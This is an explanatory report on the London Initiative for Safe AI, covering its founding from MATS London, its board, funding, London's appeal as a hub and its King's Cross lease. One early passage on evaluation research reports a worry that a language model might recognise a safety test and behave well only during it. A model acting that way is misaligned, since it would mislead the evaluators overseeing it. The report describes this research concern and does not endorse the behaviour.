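# The London Initiative for Safe AI and London's AI safety offices

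## What LISA is and how it began

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity that runs a shared office in London for people who work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The office opened in September 2023. Most of the people in it work for other organisations or for themselves, and LISA provides them with desks, meeting rooms, meals and administrative help. LISA had five full-time employees of its own when it advertised for a chief executive in early 2025. At that time, the office housed organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, along with at least six training and research programmes and individuals affiliated with more than 50 other institutions.

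LISA is a hub, a place where many separate AI safety organisations, researchers and programmes work close together, usually around one shared office. Constellation and FAR Labs, both in Berkeley, California, are American examples. Some occupants of a hub stay for years, including resident organisations, which are independent employers whose staff work from the office. Others come as a programme cohort, a group that takes a fixed-length training or research programme together and then leaves. A typical example is ARENA, a bootcamp that teaches machine-learning engineering for AI safety. It brought 26 people to LISA from 25 May to 26 June 2026, according to its report on the course.

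One of the three main kinds of work residents do is evaluation, which means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. An example is *Taken out of context*, which LISA listed among papers with authors working mainly from its office. The researchers trained language models on a written description of a test, without worked examples, and found that the models could pass it if the training data was varied enough. Larger models did better. The researchers worried that a model with this ability might recognise a safety test and behave well only during the test.

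Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an output. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a model's inner workings hard to read. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also on LISA's list, describes training a second network to break a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Automated scoring rated these features easier to interpret than those found by other methods.

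The third kind, AI governance, is work on the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how people develop and use AI. One organisation can do more than one kind. Apollo Research's *Team* page, for example, lists policy researchers and a head of AI governance alongside its technical staff.

### London before September 2023

MATS's *Summer 2023* page also lists both of those papers as the work of its fellows. MATS began as the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), so older documents call it SERI MATS. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Its main base is in Berkeley, and LISA grew out of its London branch.

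That branch existed because some scholars wanted to continue their research after the main programme ended. MATS calls these further months of funded research the extension phase. For the winter 2022–23 cohort, MATS planned six weeks of part-time online training, then two months in Berkeley, and possibly two more months in Berkeley or London for selected scholars.

Conjecture, a London AI company, found office space for the London scholars with money from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The first grant, $457,380 in October 2022, paid for the space and operations support for a cohort that had started in Berkeley (Open Philanthropy, *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*). A second grant, $245,000 in April 2023, funded the London extension of the third cohort (Open Philanthropy, *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*). Because each grant covered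 only one cohort, the funding was a poor basis for signing a lease.

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) started in the same circle, also with an Open Philanthropy grant to Conjecture. Its first bootcamp had five full-time participants. The second ran for six weeks from 22 May 2023 in a WeWork office at Moorgate, on the edge of London's financial district, where the MATS scholars were already working. In its call for applicants, ARENA said it expected 15 to 25 people and presented the shared office as a benefit, because trainees could talk with working researchers and see what the job was like. In its later impact report, ARENA called the place the MATS London office and thanked the MATS London team. It described the bootcamp as quite expensive to run, but expected the next one to cost less per desk because LISA had by then found its own space.

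A small hub was already running in rented rooms by the summer of 2023, and some of its people had begun to found organisations that would need office space. Marius Hobbhahn, who started Apollo Research, had been in MATS's winter 2022–23 cohort, according to its alumni page *Kay Kozaronek*. Leap Labs, another early resident of LISA, was a MATS spin-out.

### How MATS London became LISA

The staff who had run the London branch set up LISA together with the two directors of MATS. LISA's first public funding proposal describes who did what:

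- **Mike Brozowski**, operations director, had managed the business side of MATS in London and, before that, operations at several financial technology firms.
- **James Fox**, research director, was finishing a doctorate in computer science at Oxford. He co-led LISA and oversaw its research priorities and strategy.
- **Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith**, the co-directors of MATS, were unpaid non-executive directors.
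- **Joe Murray**, operations lead, came from the MATS London operations team and ran the office day to day.
- **Nina Wolff-Ingham**, office manager, had a background in hospitality and events.

MATS says its leaders got involved in LISA because they wanted a dedicated space in London for AI safety researchers and organisations, and somewhere for MATS fellows to continue their projects. The fellows' need for space was growing. The summer 2023 cohort had 60 fellows, and its extension phase lasted four months, twice as long as the one planned for the previous winter.

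MATS had gone from running an office to being a guest in LISA's. Henry Sleight, writing for the next London extension in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, credited LISA with supporting both the scholars and the one MATS team member left in the city. MATS soon relied on the arrangement enough to make London the default location for the following cohort's extension phase.

### Timeline

Most of the formal dates come from two public records: the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry, listed under the charity's legal name, and Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a commercial copy of the company's filings. The best source for the opening and the announcement is the announcement itself, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues.

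| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2023 | The company forms, while ARENA's second bootcamp is running in Moorgate | Charity Commission, Endole |
| September 2023 | The office opens | Fox and colleagues, MATS |
| 24 October 2023 | The company changes its name | Charity Commission |
| Probably early 2024 | LISA announces itself publicly | Fox and colleagues |
| Between early 2024 and that autumn | LISA moves to the Old Street area | Charity Commission for the address, 25 Holywell Row |
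| 25 July 2024 | The company adopts new articles and three founders leave its board | Charity Commission, Endole |
| 14 January 2025 | LISA becomes a registered charity | Charity Commission |
| February 2025 | Applications close for LISA's first chief executive | LISA |
| After February 2025 | Krzysztof Bar becomes chief executive | No entry in either register |

The two approximate dates in 2024 are inferences. Fox and colleagues named ARENA as a current guest in the announcement, and ARENA planned its first bootcamp at LISA for January and February 2024, which suggests a date early that year. They also mentioned plans for a larger office. LISA had one by the time ARENA's fourth bootcamp finished on 4 October, since ARENA listed the bigger space, with some 80 to 100 people in it, among the changes since the first quarter. The company's registered address is less useful evidence. It was Techspace,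 a serviced office on Commercial Road in east London, until 27 March 2024, and then changed to Old Bond Street in the West End, which looks like a correspondence address.

Becoming a charity changed who controlled LISA. Fox, Brozowski and Smith all resigned as company directors on the day the new articles came in, while Kidd stayed. Trustees of English charities cannot normally draw a salary from the charity they govern, which would explain why Fox and Brozowski left but not why Smith, who was unpaid, also resigned. In 2026 the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* page listed six trustees under a senior barrister, Charles Ciumei. They included Kidd and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, the organisation behind FAR Labs. Through these two, the board has close ties to one of the office's main users and to a comparable hub in Berkeley. Those ties bring useful experience, but also an obvious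 conflict of interest to manage when LISA decides whom to host and on what terms.

The charity's legal purposes are to advance education in AI safety, partly by supporting research and publishing the results, and to protect the public by contributing to the safe development and regulation of AI. LISA's later strategy document follows this wording, describing LISA's mission as advancing AI safety "for the public benefit by supporting education and research". The announcement had put individual researchers and small organisations first, and LISA's events calendar still did so in May 2026.

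Fox and Brozowski led LISA jointly until the search for a chief executive. When LISA advertised the job on the forum LessWrong, at a salary of £95,000 to £125,000, one reader asked why an organisation that had managed without a chief executive now wanted one. The listed duties suggest that LISA needed someone to find more donors, analyse its impact and report to the board of trustees it had only just acquired as a charity. Bar took the post. The registers give no date for the appointment because they list trustees and company directors, and Bar is neither.

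### The theory of change

LISA's theory of change is its account of how it expects its activities to lead to its goal. It divides a career into phases, from a talented and motivated person to a researcher producing high-impact safety work. Fox and colleagues placed the critical bottleneck between the third and fourth phases, when someone has finished training but is not yet doing productive research. They chose to work on that gap because individuals find it hard to close by themselves. Many strong people leave MATS or a relevant doctorate and cannot find a job in AI safety, because existing organisations and universities have few to offer. Their remaining options are to work independently or start something new.

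Fox and colleagues, the founders of a shared office, argued that people working alone get less done because they have nobody to keep up their motivation or challenge their ideas. They concluded that support should go mostly to people who already have a mentor or collaborators, or whose record is strong enough that they will do well once they meet some.

Founders without a large network can also struggle to find a co-founder, a first employee or a research partner. New groups may also have to create a legal entity before they can accept a grant. LISA proposed to help with this through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation receives and administers money for a project that has no legal structure. LISA did not yet offer this service at the time of the announcement.

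Researchers in an ordinary coworking space may also not be free to discuss sensitive findings, and they have nobody nearby who can help install a machine-learning library or criticise an early idea. Very small organisations struggle to attract well-known speakers on their own, but a building full of them can. LISA's early guests included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

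Kidd has since also argued, in an interview with the podcaster Jacob Haimes, that much of what people in the field know is never published, in some cases because saying it publicly would look bad, and that people pass it on through personal acquaintance. He added that he could make at most 300 contacts by visiting an online programme with 300 members, but that far more connections would be possible if those 300 came to a hub and met a thousand others. Kidd thinks a visitor can get a large part of this benefit in about three months. If he is right, the case for hosting short programmes is stronger than the case for permanent desks.

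None of this creates jobs, and LISA's argument starts from the shortage of jobs. In a comment under ARENA's report on its second bootcamp, a participant wrote that after several months with little or no funding, they preferred to work on safety but saw a good chance of taking a job advancing AI capabilities instead. Office space would not have solved that problem. The founders also had in mind annual research fellowships for people with a proven record, but by early 2025 LISA was describing the coworking space as its primary project and did not mention fellowships in its advert for a chief executive.

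The early evidence for the part of the theory about company and contacts comes from LISA's testimonials. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs wrote that her first full-time research hire was a former ARENA participant she had met in the office. Sleight reported that one MATS scholar had taken a role at a member organisation and that several others had begun projects with LISA members they had not worked closely with before. LISA collected these statements itself, and four of the five people who wrote them sat on its advisory board, so their general praise should count for little. The hires and joint projects are better evidence because an outsider could check them, though some of these people might have met anyway in such a small field.

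## Choosing the city: the case for London

LISA grew out of an existing MATS branch in London rather than picking the city from a list. Fox and colleagues published five reasons for the location some months after the office opened. They did not compare London with other candidates in any detail, so anyone planning a hub would need to check each reason separately.

### The labs' offices

Fox and colleagues called London the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area with offices from all the major AI labs, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Being near these labs is useful for a hub because lab researchers can mentor trainees and give talks, and because the labs hire. Some early LISA residents went on to safety jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

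Google DeepMind has the most people. It employs around 2,000 in the UK, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Google has been in King's Cross, just north of central London, since 2016 and is still adding space there. Constantin (2026) reported in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that Google was moving teams into a new 11-storey building. In November, Alessi (2026) announced in *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* that Google planned to buy 6 Pancras Square.

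OpenAI is much smaller in London. It had about 30 researchers there in February 2026 (Bowden, 2026, *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London*). Including sales, support and policy staff, it had around 200 employees in the city when it announced its first permanent London office, which will open in King's Cross in 2027 with room for 544 (RTÉ, *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*). The office is 88,500 square feet, according to Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised on the lease. OpenAI says its London researchers will be responsible for key parts of model development, including work on evaluation and on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Many LISA residents do similar work, but OpenAI's plans for London were still mostly unrealized when it had 30 researchers there.

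Anthropic had more than 200 London employees when it took a new office for up to 800, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. CoStar News identified the building as 1 Triton Square, near Regent's Park. A lease doesn't guarantee that a company will move in. Meta agreed in 2021 to rent the same building for 20 years, never moved anyone in, and paid £149 million to end the lease in September 2023, the month LISA opened, as UKTN (2023) reported. The owner, British Land, then wanted to turn the surrounding estate into a life sciences centre. Demand from that sector weakened, and British Land let the refurbished building to Anthropic instead, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI's office land grab*.

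Meta kept three other London sites. Dezeen's *Meta office in King's Cross* describes new offices for engineers working on Instagram, advertising, workplace software and virtual reality. This work is of little use to a safety hub. Meta has also advertised a London research engineering job in Superintelligence Labs, its AI division.

London is probably no longer the only city that passes Fox and colleagues' test. Google DeepMind lists Paris among its locations, OpenAI advertises a job there, and Anthropic (2025) announced a Paris office in November 2025. Meta's *Research Scientist* (2025), an advert reposted on a job board, sought people for a Superintelligence Labs team in Paris. New York is a bigger rival. Anthropic has leased a 466,000-square-foot building there, almost three times the size of its London space, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building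 lease* (2026). TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's New York office was already its largest after San Francisco and that the company planned to double its staff there to 1,000 within the year. The original claim may well have been right in early 2024, since Anthropic's previous New York office, leased that year, was only 15,000 square feet.

An AI safety hub needs researchers nearby, and London probably still leads Europe on that measure, mostly because of Google DeepMind. Counting lab offices is a poor way to compare cities, because labs now open sales offices in many of them. Anthropic describes its Paris and Munich offices as hubs for commercial growth, policy and partnerships. It and OpenAI were both looking for more space in Dublin in late 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025).

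### The wider office boom

AI companies took more than 700,000 square feet of London office space in the first half of 2026, over twice their total for all of 2025. They accounted for as much as a third of central London lettings in the second quarter. *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand* (Koopman, 2026) takes these figures from a report by the property company JLL for Opportunity London, which promotes investment in the city. JLL and Opportunity London both benefit when London property looks attractive, but Constantin's figures also rise, from 130,000 square feet in 2024 to 211,000 in 2025 and 565,000 in the first four months of 2026.

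A few tenants account for much of this growth. JLL puts Anthropic at about 158,500 square feet and OpenAI at about 95,500 (slightly more than Osborne Clarke's number), together over a third of the half-year total. Business Quarter's *AI companies drive London office demand* (2026) cautions that many AI companies are growing from a small base, and that some may take space before they have the revenue to pay for it and later cut staff. Foreign investment is spread more widely. Koopman cites a count of 86 AI-related projects in London since 2025, against 28 in Paris, which ranked second in Europe.

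All this has both advantages and drawbacks for a charity that rents desks. ResponseSource's *Kings Cross, Euston and Old Street Amongst Most Popular Office Spaces* quotes an office broker who calls King's Cross expensive and says larger companies have less choice there. Many AI companies that start their search in King's Cross end up around Old Street, where LISA has been since 2024. LISA has agreed to lease a larger office in King's Cross, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026), so it will soon be competing for space where demand is highest.

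### People who cannot or will not move to California

Fox and colleagues described London's researchers and software engineers as an underused pool of talent. They wrote that many wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to the Bay Area because of visas, partners, family or culture.

The labs' behaviour supports the first half of this. Anthropic and OpenAI had roughly 400 people in London between them and have taken offices with room for more than 1,300. OpenAI announced its new office a week after it paused its main British data centre project, blaming regulation and energy costs. Given those complaints, the people it could hire there were probably a large part of London's attraction.

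None of that shows how many of those people would have refused to move. "Underused" was also a better description in early 2024 than it is now. A good machine-learning engineer in London has more employers to choose from, and Constantin reported that the American companies were bidding up pay for the talent that British startups need. Safety charities recruit from the same pool, so they have the same problem.

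The best evidence would come from asking everyone who applies to a London programme whether they would also accept a place in Berkeley, and if not, why. MATS is well placed to do this because it works in both cities. If most applicants said they would go to either city, the case for a second hub would be much weaker.

### Immigration, with a worked example

Fox and colleagues wrote that Britain had introduced favourable immigration requirements for researchers, and that training programmes came to London particularly because British rules were easier than American ones. They named no visa route, fee or waiting time, so a founder would need to check this advantage against both governments' current rules, for the whole path from trainee to employee.

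Suppose a Brazilian graduate wins a place on a three-month research programme in London. Near the end, a five-person organisation in the same building offers her a job. She has several separate problems to solve:

1. **Getting in for the programme.** She needs to know whether the immigration authorities will treat it as study, work or a visit. A stipend, or research done for a host organisation, could change the answer. If permission takes longer than the gap between her offer and the start date, she misses the cohort however generous the rules are.
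2. **Moving from the programme to the job.** She may be able to apply from inside the country, or she may have to leave and wait. Someone has to cover her living costs in the meantime, and the employer has to hold the job open.
3. **Finding an employer that can sponsor her.** A new five-person organisation may never have hired from abroad. This is where a hub can help. LISA offered immigration support from the start and planned to act as an employer of record, meaning the legal employer of someone who works day to day for another group.
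4. **Staying if the job ends.** Small safety organisations often depend on short grants. If her right to remain depends on one of them, she is taking a risk that a British colleague is not.

The same graduate would face the same four problems in Berkeley, so it is more useful to compare the total fees, months of waiting and risk of refusal across all the steps in each country. A country that readily admits her for three months but makes it hard for her to take a job is good for a visiting programme but bad for building a resident community. Splitting the path between countries can also make things worse. Someone who did the main MATS programme in Berkeley and the extension phase in London needed permission from both governments unless they were a citizen of one of the two countries.

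### Access to government

In early 2024, the British government's involvement in AI safety looked like a straightforward reason to choose London. Britain had hosted the first AI safety summit and founded an AI Safety Institute, and Fox and colleagues added that policymakers and researchers were all within 30 minutes of one another.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated this as a significant change of approach and reported it alongside a deal for Anthropic to help transform public services. AISI has continued to test new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, so technical researchers in London still have people in government nearby to talk to.

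But ministers also want AI companies to invest. City AM reported that British officials had courted Anthropic after it clashed with the US government over military uses of its models, and that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called the company's expansion a "vote of confidence" in the country. Wanting investment gives officials a reason to prefer research that makes AI products more reliable over research that argues for delaying them. A hub near Whitehall can get meetings more easily, but whether those meetings change anything depends on the government's priorities, which could change before a founder's lease ends.

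### Transport links

Fox and colleagues saw London as a short-term base for researchers from the US, Europe and the rest of the UK who wanted to meet people in companies, universities and government. Trains run from King's Cross and St Pancras to Cambridge and the continent, and from Paddington to Oxford.

Besides its resident organisations, LISA's early members included remote workers affiliated with Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, though their affiliations do not show how often they came in. Several European capitals have good railways and a large airport. London's particular advantage is that Oxford and Cambridge are both close enough for a day trip, which matters more to a hub that hosts occasional visitors than to one used mostly by permanent staff.

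### Regular programme cohorts

The last reason listed was that London already had regular cohorts from the MATS extension, ARENA, LASR Labs (a London research programme) and PIBBS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. The programmes have continued to run cohorts there, including ARENA's at LISA in summer 2026.

The cohorts are a weaker argument for London than they seem, because Fox and colleagues wrote that they came for the city's other advantages, especially immigration. Counting the cohorts separately therefore counts those advantages twice. The two directors of MATS also helped found LISA, so the founders partly brought that customer with them. For a founder elsewhere, a programme that has already committed to the city is still worth a lot, since it will fill desks from the first month, but a founder can't count on one that might come once the office exists.

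### What London costs

The big labs may pay better in London than the usual complaint about the city's lower salaries suggests. The job board Inference Jobs listed an OpenAI software engineering role in London at $200,000 to $370,000 a year. In San Francisco, an Android engineering role with the same "Applied Foundations" label paid $255,000 to $325,000, and some other OpenAI jobs went up to $385,000. These are a few adverts for different jobs at one company, so they don't show what researchers earn in general.

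Within London, labs pay much more than charities. LISA offered its first chief executive at most £125,000. Low salaries are bad for researchers, but they let a funder employ more people with the same grant. If London labs pay close to Californian rates, the city's safety organisations have to raise pay or lose people, and the saving shrinks.

Housing is a particular problem for people on short programmes, who need it for a few months and may still be paying rent at home. LISA listed help with accommodation among its services, which suggests that residents needed it. But the Bay Area is also very expensive, so the cost of housing is a better argument for a cheaper third city than for Berkeley.

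Distance from headquarters is harder to fix. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, which is normally eight hours behind London, so London's working day ends about when San Francisco's begins. A London researcher who wants to know what those companies are worried about this month will often hear it later than someone in Berkeley. The problem is different for people who mostly want to work with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. OpenAI has also promised to give its London team responsibility for evaluation and alignment, which would help if the company keeps its promise.

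### One dense centre or several

The most serious objection to London is that a small field might do better in one place. Ryan Kidd argues for hubs on the grounds that people make far more useful contacts where more of the field is gathered, which seems to imply that everyone should go to the largest hub.

The disagreement is about splitting researchers between cities, which reduces the number of possible pairs in the same city. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. If 700 researchers were in Berkeley and 300 in London (invented numbers), Berkeley would have 244,650 possible pairs and London 44,850, for a total of 289,500. If all 1,000 were in one city, there would be 499,500.

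But without a London hub, some of the 300 would have stayed at home and worked alone or left the field. If none of the 300 would have moved to Berkeley, the London hub adds all 44,850 of its pairs. If 62 or more (about a fifth of the group) would have moved, Berkeley alone would contain more pairs than the two cities together. So on this measure, the London hub is better only if a large majority of its people would have been unable or unwilling to move.

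The measure is unfair to London, because nobody can make use of 700 colleagues. If each person benefits from at most 150 good contacts, both cities are already large enough. Splitting the field then loses almost no useful contacts, and London helps whenever it keeps even one person in the field who would not have gone to California. The real benefit of a larger centre is probably somewhere between what these two assumptions imply. The best-connected people and the rarest specialists gain most from a very large centre, while a new researcher looking for one or two collaborators can do well in a smaller one.

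Fox and colleagues did not answer this objection directly. When they asked whether other institutes made LISA redundant, they replied that more institutes are good for AI safety and that individuals benefit from having a choice. Choice does benefit individuals, but scattering people can still harm the field. Their argument about research agendas supports a better reply. They wanted LISA to support many agendas so that they would not all fail together, and people in a second city may be less likely to pick up the same assumptions from the same conversations. That benefit disappears if the same funders, programmes and mentors run both hubs, which is a real concern given LISA's close ties to MATS and FAR AI.

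If Kidd is right that about three months at a hub is enough, a person who can get a US visa can live in London and still make most of the contacts they need in California by visiting.

The case for London rests mainly on people who would not otherwise move, and Google DeepMind is the strongest local attraction. Immigration rules may strengthen that case, but only for people who can get from a programme to a job.

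### Questions to ask about any city

- Who would use a desk there next month? LISA could name MATS scholars, ARENA and several new organisations. A founder who can name nobody should run a programme in rented rooms first.
- How many of those people would otherwise move to an existing hub? Ask them before signing a lease, and ask what stops them.
- How many researchers do the nearby labs employ, leaving out sales and support staff, and which of them have agreed to mentor or speak?
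- Can a foreign trainee get from the programme to a job without a long gap? Work through the steps for the nationalities that apply most often.
- Which officials would read the research, and would they still want it after a change of minister?
- Could the hub survive both a continued AI boom, with higher rents and salaries, and a collapse that empties the labs' new offices?
- Would the same money do more good if it paid for people to spend three months at a hub that already exists?

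## Paying for the office and deciding its size

A shared research office can be funded by grants, fees from its residents, and fees from programmes that book desks for a cohort. It owes rent and wages even when desks are empty, so choosing the wrong size can make the project fail. LISA recently agreed to lease 82,000 square feet in King's Cross, probably enough for several times as many people as its first public budget allowed for.

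### What LISA charges

A hot desk at LISA (any free desk, first come, first served) costs £30 a day, £120 a week or £450 a month. A dedicated place costs £648 a month, and weekday lunches and dinners add £340. LISA listed these prices online in August 2025, including VAT, Britain's 20% sales tax.

At those rates, a five-person organisation with dedicated places and all meals would pay about £59,000 a year, much less than the salary LISA offered its first chief executive. A 26-person programme, the size of ARENA's summer 2026 bootcamp, would pay about £25,700 for a month.

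Many people pay less. When LISA first announced itself, it said it charged long-term residents varying rates depending on their circumstances and hosted a limited number of short-term visitors for free. Organisations are probably the steadiest payers. According to LISA's *Membership overview*, they can reserve fixed desks and private offices and run programmes in the building, while many visiting members mainly work elsewhere and come in occasionally.

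After VAT, LISA keeps £540 of the £648 monthly price, or £6,480 a year for each dedicated place. If it filled 120 places all year at full price, it would collect about £778,000, not counting meals.

### Three budgets for 120 people

In its first public funding proposal, LISA gave donors three versions of its annual budget, all for an office with room for 120 researchers.

| Version | What it pays for | Cost per year | Cost per place |
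|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | LISA's staff and minimal office functions | $1.22 million | about $10,200 |
| Core | Basic, plus subsidised space for individuals and new organisations | $2.28 million | $19,000 |
| Core + Fellowships | Core, plus research fellowships | $3.74 million | about $31,200 |

The most likely reason Core cost $1.06 million more than Basic is that Basic left residents to pay part of the cost, while Core replaced their fees with grants. If Basic had already covered the whole cost of 120 desks, giving some of them away would have added little to the bill. The explanation also fits the size of the increase, which comes to about £580 a month for each place at LISA's exchange rate, close to the £540 it later kept from a dedicated desk.

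If that is right, the office cost about $2.28 million a year, or £1.8 million, and fees from a full office at list price would have covered a little under half of it. If Basic was the full cost, the same fees would have covered about four fifths. Neither share is exact, because the prices are from a later date than the budget, but in both cases LISA would have needed grants even with every desk taken. Someone planning a similar office would benefit from asking for a budget that lists total costs and expected fees separately.

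Fellowships added another $1.46 million. LISA assumed ten fellows at about $100,000 each, or $1 million in total, which leaves $460,000 unexplained. Fellows were to meet LISA's research director every two weeks and report on their progress every three months, which one director could probably manage without much extra help. Computing costs or more staff might explain the difference. LISA offered further details to anyone who asked, and a donor considering the largest version should have asked for them. The cost per place is misleading here because ten people would have received most of the added money.

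LISA asked for at least 12 months of funding and stressed that its members needed stability for longer. It set the budget in dollars, at $1.27 to the pound, although it pays its bills in pounds. At the rate of about $1.31 applied to a grant in July 2024, the Basic budget would have been worth roughly £30,000 less.

### The grants LISA has received

Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, a programme that made fast grants, paid for the first six months. LISA did not say how much Lightspeed gave. Open Philanthropy then became by far the largest known donor. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) describes its largest published grant to LISA.

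| Date | Grant | Value in dollars | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $237,000 | $237,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2024 | £640,000 over two years | $821,248 | Coworking space | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2024 | £563,600 | $739,105 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2025 | £1,268,000 | $1,647,005 | General support | Open Philanthropy |

These add up to about $3.44 million. No later grant seems to be public, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* says some of Coefficient Giving's grants are not public, so the total is a minimum, and LISA may well have received money in 2026.

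From the second grant onwards, Open Philanthropy set the amounts in pounds. This helped LISA because the funder then carried the risk that the exchange rate would move before the money arrived.

Open Philanthropy did not publish the period its general support grants covered. If the July 2024 and March 2025 grants each covered a year, adding half of the two-year coworking grant to each gives £884,000 for the first year and £1.59 million for the second. The first figure would cover nearly all of the Basic budget, and the second would cover most of the Core budget. Both are well below the £2.9 million needed for the version with fellowships, which may be why LISA had stopped mentioning fellowships by early 2025.

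### What the accounts show

On 30 June 2024, LISA had £25,770 in the bank. If it was spending at the Basic rate of about £80,000 a month, that would have lasted about ten days. Endole also lists total assets of £517,020 and debts of £213,990, which leaves net assets of £303,040.

LISA was in a better position than its low cash balance suggests. It had £491,000 in other assets, perhaps an office deposit, prepaid rent or grant money not yet received, and Open Philanthropy's July grant was only weeks away. Still, its net assets equalled less than four months of Basic spending, a small reserve for a charity that other organisations rely on for their workplace. If a large grant had arrived three months late, LISA would have had to ask its landlord or its residents for help.

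Those accounts are from before LISA became a charity, and they don't show how much it earned from desks. Charity Commission data showed no income or spending for LISA in September 2025 or June 2026. Its next accounts, for the year to June 2025, were due by 31 March 2026. Larger English charities have to separate donations from earned income in their accounts, so a potential funder should ask for LISA's 2025 accounts first.

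### Relying on one funder

The grants all come from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the founders of Facebook. Their foundation is Good Ventures, whose *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists the March 2025 award among the foundation's grants and names Open Philanthropy as the adviser that recommended it.

Fees reduce this dependence less than a set of accounts would suggest. ARENA, one of the programmes that pays for or uses space at LISA, received a grant of £845,790 from Open Philanthropy dated January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. If ARENA spends some of that money on desks, LISA records it as earned income, but LISA would lose that income along with the grants if Open Philanthropy left the field.

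Suppose an office gets 60% of its income from one funder and 40% from fees. If half the fees come from organisations that the same funder supports, 80% of the office's income depends on that funder. This figure is a better measure of risk than the share of direct grants, and an office manager can work it out by asking each resident where the money for its desks comes from.

A new charity has good reasons to accept such an arrangement at the start. Open Philanthropy had been paying for MATS desks in London since 2022, so it already understood what the office was for. Writing one detailed application instead of ten also saves a lot of time for a charity with five employees. Few other donors would have paid for an unproven office in a field this small.

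Relying on one funder becomes riskier as the office grows. The funder can change its priorities for reasons unrelated to LISA's performance, and residents might lose their own grants in the same month. LISA wants to support many research agendas, but one funder's view of which are promising can decide both who gets a salary and who gets a desk.

By early 2025, LISA saw the need to change this. Its first chief executive was to develop new revenue as well as find more donors, and LISA's job advert asked for experience of raising money from funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, the Foresight Institute and government programmes. The advert does not show that any of these funders had given LISA money. Fees from companies that earn their own income would diversify LISA's funding more than a grant from a second foundation with the same advisers.

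### The King's Cross lease

LISA's new office will take up six floors of The Reflector, a 200,000-square-foot building on a King's Cross campus called Tribeca. The property company Reef + Partners is developing the campus with the investment manager BlackRock. LISA has signed a pre-let, a lease agreed before a building is ready to occupy, and expects to move in during 2027. Bar, its chief executive, said LISA had already outgrown its current space and that the new one would also have room for organisations "that do not exist yet".

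This comes from an article that La Vie Zine ran in December 2026 and seems to have copied from Bisnow, a property news site. The lease is probably real, since the article includes a statement from Bar and describes the work of LISA's law firm, Lewis Silkin. But the article leaves out the terms that matter most to a funder: the rent, the length of the lease, any right to leave early, and who will pay if LISA cannot.

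#### Estimated capacity

JLL's *2-6 St. Pancras Way*, a letting agent's page for the same building, lists 33,208 square feet as space for about 308 desks, or 108 square feet (10 square metres) per desk. At that density, LISA's 82,000 square feet would hold about 760 people.

AI companies give their staff more room than this. The table's floor area and headcount for Anthropic's new London office come from City AM's *Tech firms sign for 400,000 sq ft of London office space*. Those for a King's Cross office that is evidently OpenAI's come from Allwork.Space.

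| Density used | Square feet per person | Estimated capacity of LISA's space |
|---|---|---|
| JLL's desk estimate | 108 | 760 |
| OpenAI's new office | 162 | 510 |
| Anthropic's new office | 198 | 415 |

All three capacities are estimates, and LISA has not published its own. A hub needs classrooms, a place for talks and a dining room large enough for most of its residents, so 760 desks would be a tight fit. But two people who each come in half the week can share a desk, so there could be more members than desks. Around 500 desks seems a sensible guess, which would be about four times the 120 places in the original budget.

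#### Estimated rent

The nearest useful comparison is Belgrove House, also in King's Cross. *Microsoft eyes £27m-a-year Belgrove House lease in Knowledge Quarter* (Ingham, 2026) reports that property agents expected Microsoft to pay as much as £150 per square foot there, or £27 million a year for 180,000 square feet. The drug company Merck had agreed in 2022 to pay almost £10 million a year less for the same building, or about £95 per square foot.

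| Assumed rent per square foot | Estimated rent for LISA per year | Per desk with 760 desks | Per desk with 415 desks |
|---|---|---|---|
| £95 | £7.8 million | £10,250 | £18,800 |
| £150 | £12.3 million | £16,200 | £29,600 |

These are estimates too, and LISA may be paying much less. Microsoft's £150 is the highest rent agents expected for an entire building that several tenants wanted. The Reflector was planned for life sciences, and weak demand for laboratories could have made its owners more willing to negotiate. Landlords also often give new tenants a rent-free period. Every £10 off the rent per square foot would save LISA £820,000 a year.

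Even so, these figures far exceed LISA's known income. The lower estimate is about six times the March 2025 grant, and it leaves out staff, food, service charges, local property tax and the fit-out (walls, wiring and furniture). Charities can get most of their property tax waived if they use a building mainly for charitable purposes, but that could become harder if LISA filled several floors with commercial companies.

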